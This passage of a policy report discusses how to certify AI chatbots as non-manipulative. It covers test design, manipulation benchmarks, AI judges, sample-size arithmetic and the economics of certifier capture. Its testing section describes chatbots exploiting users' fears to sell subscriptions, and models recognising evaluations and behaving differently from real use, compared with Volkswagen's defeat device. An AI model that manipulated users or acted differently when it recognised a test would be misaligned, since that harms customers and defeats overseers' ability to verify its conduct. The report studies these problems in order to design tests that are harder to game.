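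A scheme could avoid this by grading the strength of the evidence instead of the product's conduct. Every product with the mark would have to meet the same criteria in independent tests. A higher grade could mean that the certifier had also examined a year of real conversations. A buyer who ignored the grades would still know that the product had met the criteria.

### One criterion as a test

Consumer Reports bars products from exploiting a customer's stated emotional state, financial anxiety or past losses "to escalate sales pressure". The word "escalate" implies a comparison with the pressure that a calmer customer would have met. A test therefore needs two kinds of customer. For the fitness chatbot, it might run like this:

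1. The tester opens 600 accounts on the free version, in 300 pairs. Both users in a pair have the same age, knee injury and training history.
2. In the first conversation, one of them mentions that she is afraid of giving up again, as she has with everything else. The other says only that she wants to train three times a week.
3. A week later, both ask in identical words whether the premium plan is worth $20 a month.
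4. Whatever the chatbot replies, both say that they will stay on the free version for now and ask for the next day's exercises.
5. Scorers read the replies and note whether the chatbot used the fear of giving up as a reason to buy, and whether it tried again to sell the plan after the user had declined.

The week's gap matters because the chatbot in the original example brought up something the woman had said long before. A test done in one sitting would miss that.

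The pass mark could have two parts. The chatbot would fail if, in more than 3 of the 300 conversations with anxious users, it used the fear as a reason to buy. It would also fail if it renewed its pitch to anxious users over five percentage points more often than to calm ones. The second part would detect a chatbot that never mentions the fear but pushes harder because of it.

These invented numbers illustrate how a pass mark separates products. A chatbot that exploits the fear in 3% of such conversations has only about a 2% chance of meeting the first part. One that does so in 0.3% of them has about a 99% chance, and one that does so in exactly 1% has roughly a two in three chance. The standard owner has to decide which of these products should be certified before any applicant has a result to defend. How many conversations to run, and who or what should score them, are questions for the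 test design.

The hard part is defining "used the fear as a reason to buy". A chatbot that tells the anxious user that missing a week is not failure, and suggests a free reminder, has done nothing wrong. If it mentions once that the premium plan includes a weekly call with a coach, and the plan does include one, that is a relevant fact she can weigh. "People who have given up before rarely manage on the free version" is less clear. This could be a reason, however unwelcome, if the company has figures to support it, but without them it is pressure. The company should bear the burden of proof, and the standard should print examples like these next to the criterion so that two certifiers reach the same verdict.

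A chatbot that pesters every user equally could pass this test, which is one reason the certification mark also needs criteria that such a chatbot would fail.

### How a sound-looking standard came to approve Froot Loops

A precise standard can still be a bad one. In the summer of 2009, a group of large American food companies launched Smart Choices, a green tick for the front of food packages. Academic nutritionists had helped write its published nutritional criteria, which set numerical limits. Froot Loops, a sugary breakfast cereal for children, qualified for the tick.

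Froot Loops had qualified legitimately. William Neuman reported in the New York Times that September that the cereal met the requirements for fibre and vitamins and stayed within the limits for fat, sodium and sugar. The sugar limit for cereals was 12 grams per serving, and Froot Loops contained exactly 12 grams, which made it 41% sugar by weight. The head of the programme's board defended the choice by saying that a parent in a hurry might otherwise reach for a doughnut.

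A shopper would have taken the tick to mean that the food was good for her children, but under the criteria it meant something closer to "acceptable for a sugary cereal". Details that few shoppers would read had weakened the standard before the mark reached the shops. Michael Jacobson, a consumer advocate who had left the panel the year before, said that the food industry had dominated it. The US Food and Drug Administration warned that it would be concerned if the criteria steered people towards highly processed food, and by late October the programme had suspended itself.

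The same thing could easily happen to AI products. Makers of companion apps might argue that emotional attachment is the purpose of their product, and ask for a separate limit on how hard a chatbot may plead with someone who wants to log off. That limit might be stricter than current practice in the market and still allow pleading that most people would call manipulative. Some criteria do need adapting to the product, since a language tutor and a mortgage adviser sell different things. But the adapted test should still measure whether the product is non-manipulative, not just whether it is less manipulative than its competitors.

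A points total can weaken a standard even without any special limits. Suppose a certifier made each of the 19 indicators in Principle 4 worth ten points. A product that exploited people's anxieties at every opportunity but earned full marks on the other 18 indicators would score 180 out of 190, or 95%.

For years, B Lab, the non-profit that certifies businesses as "B Corps" for their social and environmental conduct, required companies to score 80 points out of 200. A company could make up for a weak record in one area with a strong one in another. B Lab dropped the points system in 2025, in what ImpactAlpha's *Short Signals* calls its biggest ever rewrite of the standards, which more than 9,000 businesses were using. Companies must now meet requirements in each of seven areas, such as fair work and climate action. Those that earn 1% or more of their revenue from harmful activities, including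 gambling and prisons, cannot qualify.

B Lab tightened its rules when it already had thousands of paying members, which is encouraging. Its case also suggests that a new AI mark should start with minimum requirements, since it would have no existing members to upset.

Requiring a pass on every criterion, however, would fail many honest products by chance. If an honest product has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each of 19 criteria, and the tests are independent, it has only a 0.98^19, or 68%, chance of passing them all. Nearly a third of honest applicants would fail. The remedy is to keep the list of strict minimums short and to allow a second test on a failed criterion with new conversations. The strict minimums could reasonably cover deception about prices, false urgency, exploiting stated fears and pressure after a refusal. Less central matters, such as the tone of a warning, could go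 into a report that accompanies the certificate.

### Who should write the standard, and how to change it

Consumer Reports offers a reasonable model for drafting a standard. It showed earlier versions to researchers, consumer advocates, people from industry and government experts, but it alone takes responsibility for the final text. A grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for part of the work. Companies' comments are worth having because companies know things about their products that no outsider does. But they should not vote on the criteria, because every applicant would want to weaken any criterion it expects to fail. In *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*, Consumer Reports warns that the industry will set its own standards if independent bodies do not set them soon.

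About 70 people from many countries drafted IEEE 7014.1 by consensus over 18 months. This process gives a document wide support, but chatbots change a lot in 18 months, and a text that so many people must accept may well end up as advice rather than requirements.

The owner of a strict standard will face considerable pressure to soften it. According to the European Commission, more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contain manipulative marketing (Kitson, 2026, *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*). If a similar share of AI products were manipulative, a strict standard would fail most of its potential customers in the first year. The owner would then have to choose between certifying few products and loosening the standard.

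Publishing the drafts helps outsiders see what has been left out. In its impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission preferred an option that included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The Act's article on personalised advertising has no such ban, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog noted the day after publication. There may be good reasons for the omission, and the blog's readers can ask for them because both documents are public.

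The proposal would also usefully let the Commission add designs to the blacklist itself, without waiting for Parliament and the Council to pass a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over how much of a law the Commission may alter in this way, because it could change entries as well as add them.

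A private standard owner could make its standard quicker to tighten than to loosen. Adding a newly discovered tactic to the banned list should take perhaps a few weeks, with a short deadline for certified products to comply. Removing a tactic, raising a permitted rate or creating a special limit for one type of product should take months and require a public consultation. Each version needs a number and a date, which should also appear on the certificate. With each change, the owner should publish the old and new wording side by side, the reason for the change and the names of the companies that asked for it.

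Few buyers will read any of that, so the owner should also publish something they can judge at a glance. Before a new version takes effect, the owner could run the old and new tests on the same products and report which ones change from fail to pass. It could also publish extracts from the worst conversations a product can have and still earn the mark. If Smart Choices had announced before its launch that the sweetest cereal to qualify was 41% sugar, people could have argued about its criteria before the tick appeared on the box.

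## Testing for manipulation when the product may recognise the test

A certifier can look for manipulation by counting manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies, which takes few resources, or by measuring how much conversations change people's choices, which requires volunteers. Researchers have done both, though mostly with underlying models rather than finished products.

### Counting tactics in the replies

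*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to bring out six "dark patterns", designs that steer users against their own intentions. The six are promoting the developer's own brand, cultivating friendship to keep the user coming back, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text the user only wanted rephrased. The researchers put each prompt once to each of 14 models, and three of those models judged all 9,240 replies. Dark patterns appeared in 48% of replies on average, from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%.

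The prompts invite manipulation, so the 48% does not show how often it happens in ordinary conversations. In one prompt, a lonely user asks the chatbot to be a friend. The figure for sycophancy may be too low, because those prompts asked the models to endorse conspiracy theories such as a flat Earth. A chatbot that refuses to do that might still praise a customer for a foolish purchase. DarkBench also leaves out some sales tactics, such as "confirmshaming", which makes customers feel bad about saying no. The fitness chatbot did something very similar, and Kran and colleagues suspect that confirmshaming may be common in products that push subscriptions.

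HumaneBench also tests how much instructions change a model's behaviour. Building Humane Technology ran its 800 scenarios on 15 models under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to put people's wellbeing first, and instructions to disregard it. With no special instructions, all 15 behaved acceptably. Instructions to put wellbeing first raised scores by 16% on average, according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* (2025). When instructed to disregard wellbeing, ten models became actively harmful. Rumage reports that only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 held up. Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* reports an earlier run in which three of 14 models held up and 71% failed.

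Nearly every model did badly at respecting users' attention, even without adverse instructions. After hours of conversation, models encouraged people to keep chatting instead of suggesting a break.

The models in HumaneBench are now a year old, and newer ones may resist bad instructions better. But the pattern also appears in AILuminate, a general safety test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned good ratings on it in normal use, but every model did worse when testers attacked its safeguards.

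A paragraph of instructions can therefore undo a model's good behaviour, so certifiers have another reason to test the finished product. Kran and colleagues could not test finished products systematically, because companies keep their chatbots' instructions private. Those instructions will seldom be as crude as HumaneBench's. The fitness company would not tell its chatbot to disregard people's wellbeing, but it might well tell it to sell more premium plans.

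### Measuring the effect on people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a question about public policy, investments or health supplements. About a third of them read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. For half of this group, the researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. For the other half, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

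In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. A company can therefore get some manipulation just by giving its chatbot a target, even if the company forbids deception.

Using more tactics did not reliably change more minds. In the investment experiments, among participants who began with a view opposed to the model's goal, 65% changed sides after talking to the model when it was told to manipulate, 62% when it was given only a goal, and 35% after reading the cards instead. In the policy conversations, participants changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear and guilt, and more when it maligned other people, though these are only correlations.

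Good arguments may explain much of the effect. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts. This is a further reason to base the verdict on tactics and to use experiments on people to decide which products and tactics to examine most closely.

Results from one setting do not carry over well to another. The model influenced people most on investments and least on health. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues did not study companionship or romance, so their results are weak evidence about companion apps. They also could not ethically expose anyone to real harm, and participants risked a few dollars at most.

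Experiments on people become expensive when the effect is small, because they need more participants. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the effect was so large that about 25 people per group would have given an 80% chance of detecting it, by the usual formula. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, a certifier would need about 1,100 people per group. A large company might be able to afford that for its mortgage adviser, but not every fitness app maker could.

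### Who reads the transcripts

Human experts cannot read thousands of conversations for every applicant, so researchers mostly use AI judges, which are language models instructed to look for particular behaviour. These judges are good at obvious cases. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used agreed with experts' labels on 94.8% of clear examples. On a harder set, which included many borderline cases, it matched ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time.

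On a small sample of the hard cases, human experts and ordinary raters agreed with each other no more often than chance, and the experts agreed only slightly better with the AI judge. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore have no right answer until the standard defines one, which is another reason to print worked examples beside each criterion.

An AI judge can agree with humans on most replies and still miss most violations. When judging sycophancy in DarkBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human annotators on 89% of replies but caught only 35% of those the humans considered sycophantic. Its agreement rate was high because most replies were not sycophantic, and it usually recognised those. The Gemini judge also rated Gemini models as less biased towards their maker's brand than the Claude and GPT judges did. A certifier should therefore publish what share of known violations its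 judge catches, and should not rely on a judge from the company whose model it is testing.

The choice of rating scale also matters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared human and AI ratings on three scales and found that agreement varied substantially with the scale and was closest on a scale from 0 to 5. An applicant and a certifier could therefore disagree in good faith about a score that depends partly on the scale used. A yes-or-no question about a specific tactic leaves less room for such disagreement, though someone still has to decide borderline cases.

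The reliability of a test also depends on the number of human raters. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents a method for dividing a budget between more test items and more raters per item. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the usual three to five raters per item are too few, and reliable results require at least ten.

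Having ten people rate every conversation would be too expensive in a test of thousands, but affordable for the few conversations that decide the verdict. Suppose a judge catches 80% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If 3 conversations in a test of 3,000 are manipulative, the judge will flag 2 or 3 of them and about 30 innocent ones. Without human review, the company would fail mostly because of false alarms. A panel of ten people could read all the flagged transcripts in a day or two. The panel should also read a random sample of the unflagged ones to learn what the judge is missing.

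### Long conversations and users with a history

DarkBench judges one reply at a time, but the fitness chatbot used something the woman had told it long before. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test that uses longer conversations. A language model plays a user with a hidden aim and raises certain points at set moments, so every chatbot faces the same critical turns. The simulated user responds freely between those turns. The first release covers ten models, about 800 kinds of behaviour and 48,540 conversations.

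Some failures appeared only gradually. One model offered a balanced way to think about a job offer, but when the user pressed for a definite answer, it told them to turn the job down. In the tests for addictive design, models avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time in emotionally oriented conversations. MIT Media Lab warns that its scores come from stress tests and do not estimate how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use. An independent expert panel agreed with the AI judge on 15 of the 18 behaviours it reviewed, though the experts often disagreed among themselves.

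Trained people can play the user instead. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes mPACT, a benchmark in which psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots and show both subtle and explicit signs of risk. A psychologist may notice pressure that a script would miss, but costs far more per conversation. The company that runs mPACT earns money by advising the leading AI laboratories, and a certifier would at least have to disclose such a tie.

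The test also has to include different kinds of user. Evidence is mixed on whether personal tailoring makes chatbots more persuasive. As Akbulut and colleagues note, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. Chatbots may also treat some groups worse without any deliberate tailoring. MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* reports that leading models did worse for people with weaker English, less formal education or origins outside the United States. A certifier that uses only fluent, well-educated testers with new accounts will therefore test the product under the conditions in which it behaves best.

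### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a certifier holds 300 conversations with a product and finds no manipulation. If the product manipulated people in a share p of such conversations, the chance of seeing none in n conversations would be (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The certifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of conversations, provided none shows manipulation.

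A popular chatbot may hold ten million conversations a day, and even a low rate then affects many people.

| Clean conversations in the test | Rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Manipulative conversations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above about 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01% | 1,000 |

These limits are too low if the judge misses manipulative conversations. If it catches 80% of them, a test of 300 conversations is about as informative as a test of 240 with a perfect judge, and the limit rises to 1.25%. If it catches only 35%, as the Gemini judge did with sycophancy, the limit is nearly 3%.

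The limits also get worse when the standard tolerates a few failures. In the fitness chatbot test described earlier, a product could exploit the user's fear in 3 of 300 conversations and still pass. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%.

Averages can hide harm to the people most at risk. Suppose that 2% of users are in serious financial trouble and that a chatbot exploits only them. A random sample of 300 conversations would include about six of theirs. If none of the six showed manipulation, the certifier could rule out only a manipulation rate above 39% for that group. It should therefore test each group it wants to protect separately, with perhaps 300 conversations per group, and report a separate result for each.

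### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

All this arithmetic depends on the product behaving the same way in tests as it does with customers. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently. American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's software detected these tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

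The researchers who made the discovery were not looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned West Virginia University to measure how clean American diesels were in everyday driving. The team fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. It reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the roads or the equipment for the Volkswagen results.

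Volkswagen spent more than a year attributing the gap between its cars' laboratory and road emissions to technical problems, and recalled cars for a software update that did not close it. It admitted the deception in September 2015, only after regulators threatened to withhold approval from its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the cheating software. The regulators could refuse approval without proving intent, because the unexplained gap was reason enough. A contract for an AI mark could give the certifier the same right.

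### When a chatbot recognises a test

Hand writes in *Test AI, Against What?* that a car cannot tell it is on a test track, whereas a language model may well recognise a test. Volkswagen's cars were an exception, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. A chatbot company could detect tests with much cruder signals, such as new accounts with no payment history or many accounts on the same network. The paired test described earlier, in which 600 users ask the same question in identical words, would be easy to spot. The tester should vary the wording from pair to pair and spread the conversations over several weeks.

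A model may also recognise a test without any help from the company. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that models increasingly adjust their behaviour when they detect a test. They cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and no longer considers pre-release capability tests sufficient on their own.

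That evidence mostly concerns safety tests rather than sales conversations, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. But tests of manipulation can look artificial, since real customers rarely reveal a weakness and then immediately ask about the price. ImpactBench's simulated users make typing errors to seem more natural, and experts rated 81.4% of a sample of their conversations as realistic. A capable model might well recognise some of the rest as tests.

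A company can also pass a test, deliberately or not, because its model was trained on the test's prompts. The prompts in DarkBench and HumaneBench are public, and Kran and colleagues suggest that developers train their models on DarkBench to remove the dark patterns. This may well improve the models, but it makes DarkBench unreliable as a test of them. A model could learn not to call itself empathetic when a user asks, but still plead with a user who wants to leave.

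*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a subtler trick, in which a company mixes two products that would each fail. Suppose the standard allows invented deadlines in at most 1% of conversations and exploitation of fear in at most 1%. Version A invents deadlines in 1.5% of conversations and exploits fear in 0.1%. Version B has the reverse rates. Both fail, but a company that randomly assigns each conversation to one of them has a rate of 0.8% on each criterion and passes without making any customer better off.

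Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator who sees only a product's outputs can exclude every bad provider and keep every good one only if any mixture of failing products also fails. A checklist of separate limits usually breaks this condition. In the example, a limit of 1% on the two tactics combined would work, because A, B and any mixture of them have a combined rate of 1.6%. A certifier with access to the company's records could also test each version separately.

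### Tests that are harder to game

Secret test items are the simplest remedy, but they do not stay secret for long because every question goes to the company's servers, where the company can read it. A certifier should therefore use each item for only one round. For the next round, it could keep the critical moments of a scenario and generate new characters and wording around them, much as ImpactBench does. After each round, it could publish the old items so that companies and outside researchers can check whether the test was fair. New items would stop a model from reciting learned answers, but the model could still detect that the conversation resembles a test.

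Covert accounts make it harder for the company to treat testers differently. Consumer Reports already uses them for financial apps. According to Hand, the testers open an account, put money in it and use it like any other customer, and nobody at the company knows which account is theirs. Companies often prohibit automated or false accounts, so an applicant for the mark would have to give permission in advance without learning when the tests will happen. Identity checks could make it difficult to open covert accounts at a bank. For a fitness app, testers would mainly need time, subscriptions and phone numbers.

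The certifier should then also run the same scenarios openly, because a gap between open and covert results suggests that the open test was recognised. Suppose it holds 300 open conversations and 300 covert ones and finds 12 violations, all in the covert conversations. If the product behaved the same way in both, the chance of all 12 falling in the covert conversations would be 1 in 2^12, or 1 in 4,096. The certifier could refuse the mark without finding out whether the company or the model had recognised the open test. But if the model recognises both kinds of conversation as tests, the comparison will show no gap.

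Real conversations avoid that problem because there is no test to recognise. They also include users and situations that no tester would think of. The number of conversations need not be an obstacle, since an MIT study examined 16 million chatbot responses about an election (Fortune, 2025). But those researchers collected answers to their own questions, and other people's private conversations require much more care. The certifier could run its judge inside the company's systems and show human reviewers only flagged excerpts, with names and other identifying details removed. Users should know about this and be able to refuse.

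Redacting conversations to protect privacy can hide manipulation. The fitness chatbot's remark about giving up was manipulative because of what the woman had confided, which a careful redaction might remove. Reviewers may sometimes need the user's permission to see the whole conversation. The company could also delete conversations that reflect badly on it before the certifier draws its sample. To check for this, the certifier can search the logs for its own covert conversations, especially those in which the chatbot misbehaved. If those are missing, other conversations probably are too.

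Logs record what the chatbot told an anxious customer, but not what it would have told her if she had been calm. Company experiments can help, because online companies routinely show different versions of a message to randomly chosen users and keep the version that performs best. If the fitness company tried five ways of offering the premium plan and kept the one that mentioned past failures, its records would show both the choice and the reason for it. The company can also detect small effects, since it can put far more than 1,100 people in each group.

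Records of these experiments would probably be a certifier's best evidence of what a company is trying to achieve. They also depend the most on the company's honesty, because it can run fewer experiments, describe them vaguely or leave some out. A certifier should ask for the complete list, compare it with the changes it has seen in the product, and require a senior manager to sign a statement that the list is complete. It should fail any company that refuses to provide the records, and require other evidence as well before giving a pass.

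These methods compensate for one another's weaknesses, but a scheme does not need all of them for every product. An app with few users might need only covert conversations with fresh test items. A companion app with millions of lonely users, or an adviser that sells financial products, should also have to open its logs and experiments to inspection.

### What a pass allows the mark to claim

A pass is evidence that a particular version uses the listed tactics at no more than a certain rate in the kinds of conversation tested. It cannot prove that the product never manipulates anyone, however many conversations testers hold. For the fitness chatbot, the certificate might read: "In March 2027, testers held 3,000 covert conversations in English with FitCoach 4.2 on its mobile app. They found none of the 12 banned sales tactics. This supports a rate of violations below about 0.1% in conversations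 of this kind." If the judge is known to miss some violations, the certifier should raise the maximum rate accordingly.

The full claim is too long for a logo, but the short version still has to be true. "Passed independent tests for manipulation", with the year, would be accurate. The standard owner should stop companies from using inaccurate words such as "non-manipulative" or "manipulation-free" in advertisements that show the mark. When the product changes substantially, the claim also has to lapse or the product has to be retested, since an update can alter the chatbot's behaviour overnight.

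The certificate should report results from different methods separately, because a violation rate from real conversations measures what customers experienced, while a rate from stress tests measures how the product behaves when someone provokes it. A product could reasonably have a rate of 0.5% in stress tests and 0.01% in its logs, and an average of the two would be meaningless. If the certifier had no access to logs or company experiments, the certificate should record that. A company that wants to make a stronger claim can open its records or pay for a larger test.

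## Why certifiers paid by their clients become lenient

A certifier paid by its client must report any manipulation it finds to a company that can hire a different certifier next year. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when a certifier in that position will stay honest, and credit ratings provide a long record for testing the theory.

### Truthful certificates that reveal very little

A certifier can serve buyers badly without lying, by disclosing little. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains.

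Suppose chatbots are worth between $0 and $20 a month to subscribers who know their quality, with values spread evenly over that range. The only certifier sells its mark for just under $10 a month per subscriber and grants it to every chatbot except the very worst. Subscribers assume that a chatbot without the mark is worth nothing and that one with the mark is worth the average, $10. Every company except the worst therefore buys the mark, and the certifier collects nearly all the money subscribers pay. The mark is accurate, but subscribers learn almost nothing from it.

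The extreme version of this result depends on special conditions. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) points out that the certifier must be unable to charge different prices for different certificates. The market must also work efficiently without certification, so that information only redistributes money. This condition fails if honest chatbot companies leave the market, because a certifier that brings them back creates value it can charge for. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models sellers who choose their quality, and finds that a certifier raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

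Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a company with a chatbot worth $20 a month earns only $10 under the common mark, before paying the certifier. A second certifier could win its business with a certificate showing that the chatbot is worth $20.

After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers proposed that credit rating agencies charge a flat fee in advance, whatever rating they gave. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a truthful certifier can earn as much from flat fees as from fees that depend on the rating, by making its certificates vaguer. It gives some better and worse products the same certificate, so that their sellers will all pay the same fee. A standard owner that requires flat fees should therefore also prescribe what the certificate reports. The model leaves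 out dishonest certifiers, so it does not show whether flat fees reduce leniency.

### When honesty pays

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that can lie. In each period, a new seller arrives with a product whose quality only the seller knows. Before testing it, the certifier may offer the seller the top grade for a bribe, and skipping the test also saves the certifier its cost. Buyers discover the true quality when they use the product, and after one false grade they never trust the certifier again. The certifier stays honest if it would lose more in future fees than it can gain from one false grade.

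A bribe can take the form of extra business, which Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's false accounts, allegedly received. Sometimes the chance to save money on tests is enough to make a certifier lenient. In January 2002, the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. Strausz attributes the unreliable tests mainly to the laboratory's wish to cut costs. A chatbot certifier could cut costs in a similar way by holding 300 test conversations and charging for 3,000.

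In Strausz's model, high fees help keep a certifier honest because they give it more to lose. The fee that best protects honesty is even higher than the one a monopolist would choose, because a higher fee keeps some middling products out of the scheme. Buyers then think better of uncertified products, so a bad seller gains less from a false certificate. The difference between the two fees is small, though. If tests cost nothing and the certifier receives the full value of any bribe, a monopolist would charge 25% of the best product's value, and the safest fee is about 29%.

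In the model, certifiers also have more reason to stay honest when there are few of them. A certifier with 100 clients gains no more from one false grade than a certifier with ten, but it has ten times as much to lose. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly. This conflicts with Lizzeri's case for competition. Competition may make certificates more informative, but it gives each certifier less reason to keep them honest. In practice, rival certifiers have often competed by being lenient.

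Strausz assumes that buyers always discover a false grade. Users seldom discover manipulation, so a version for AI products needs to include the chance of exposure. Let π be the certifier's yearly profit from honest work. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar due in a year's time is worth to the certifier today. Its future profits are then worth

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ).

Suppose that a false pass has a chance q of coming to light, and that exposure ends the business. Granting the false pass costs the certifier, on average, q times its future profits. It therefore stays honest as long as the side gain b, whether a bribe, extra business or a saving on tests, satisfies

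b ≤ qδπ/(1 − δ).

A certifier with a yearly profit of $2 million and a discount factor of 0.9 values its future profits at $18 million. If the chance of exposure is 2%, it will refuse any side gain below $360,000. The limit is the same if it plans to sell a false pass every year, because it faces the same choice each year until someone exposes it.

A manipulative company could easily offer more than that. In the earlier example of a market with honest and manipulative chatbots, the mark was worth up to $12 a month per subscriber to the manipulative company, or up to $360,000 a year for a company with 2,500 subscribers.

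| Chance of exposure | Largest side gain the certifier would refuse | Subscribers at which a false pass is worth that much in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3.6 million | 25,000 |
| 2% | $360,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.2% | $36,000 | 250 |

A certifier that is too lenient about manipulation probably has a low chance of being exposed. Someone would have to repeat the test on hundreds of conversations and publish a different result. The certifier could then reply that the company had since updated the chatbot, or that the certifier's own sample had been unlucky, and sometimes this would be true.

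Innocent mistakes weaken the deterrent further. An honest certifier will also pass some bad products by chance, and the public may not be able to tell these mistakes from cheating. Only the extra risk that cheating adds deters the certifier. If an honest certifier had a 1% chance of disgrace each year and a cheating one had a 2% chance, the limit would fall from $360,000 to about $165,000.

### A client that supplies a third of the profit

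A large client can give a certifier a financial reason to pass a manipulative product without offering a bribe. Suppose a certifier expects $18 million in future profits, a third of it from one AI company that will leave for good if its product fails. If the certifier fails the product, it keeps $12 million. If it passes the product, it has a 98% chance of keeping the full $18 million, which is worth $17.64 million on average. Wrongly passing the product is therefore worth $5.64 million to the certifier.

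If s is the client's share of the profit, the condition becomes

b ≤ (q − s)δπ/(1 − δ).

When s is larger than q, the limit is negative, and the certifier prefers to grant a false pass even without a side gain. The chance of exposure would have to be more than one in three to keep the certifier honest with this client. If the chance is 2%, even a client that supplies 3% of the profit is too large. A certifier of AI products could easily have such clients, because a few companies run the most widely used chatbots.

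This pressure depends on the client being able to switch certifiers. If somebody else assigns the certifier, as in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, a client that fails certification cannot punish the certifier by taking its business elsewhere.

It makes sense to ban certifiers from selling advice to the companies they certify, because consulting fees from a client give the certifier more reason to please it. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, separated auditing from consulting. Strausz warns that this could make capture more likely, because an auditor with lower future profits has less to lose. But profit protects honesty only if the client under test cannot take it away. Income from many other clients meets that condition, since the certifier would lose it only if it were exposed.

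### Why a pass can be safer than a score

A certifier can also reduce the temptation to cheat by revealing less. Pollrich and Wagner (2013) show in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that companies will pay less for a false grade when the grades differ less in value.

Suppose three kinds of chatbot are equally common and worth $8, $14 and $20 a month to subscribers who can tell them apart. Each chatbot has 3,000 subscribers. If the certifier awards three grades, the maker of an $8 chatbot could gain $12 per subscriber each month from a false top grade, or $432,000 a year, which exceeds the $360,000 limit. If the certifier instead gives the two better kinds the same pass, subscribers value a chatbot that passes at $17, the average of the two. A false pass would then gain the maker of the $8 chatbot only $9 per subscriber each month, or $324,000 a year. That is below the limit,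 so the certifier has more to lose than the company can offer.

But the best chatbot now earns $3 a month less per subscriber, so its maker has less reason to do more than barely pass. In Pollrich and Wagner's model, a certifier that values the future highly enough can publish exact results and stay honest. One that values the future somewhat less can stay honest only if its certificates are less precise, so forcing it to publish exact results could leave buyers with no certificate they can trust.

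*Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, gives another argument for simple grades. A pass-or-fail scheme can attract companies that would rather stay out than publish a mediocre score. Their example is Energy Star, a voluntary American label that shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use. A separate label, mandatory for large appliances, gives the exact figures.

These arguments favour a single pass grade for non-manipulation over bronze, silver and gold. But the monopoly certifier in Lizzeri's model also sells a single pass grade, and it sets the pass mark so low that nearly everyone meets it. The standard owner should therefore set the pass mark and should not share in the certifier's fees.

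### Who asks for the test, and what the request reveals

If being paid by clients makes certifiers lenient, buyers could pay instead. Stahl and Strausz compared the two arrangements in a market where only the seller knows whether the product is good. When sellers pay, only those with good products buy a certificate, so the buyer can infer that a product without one is bad.

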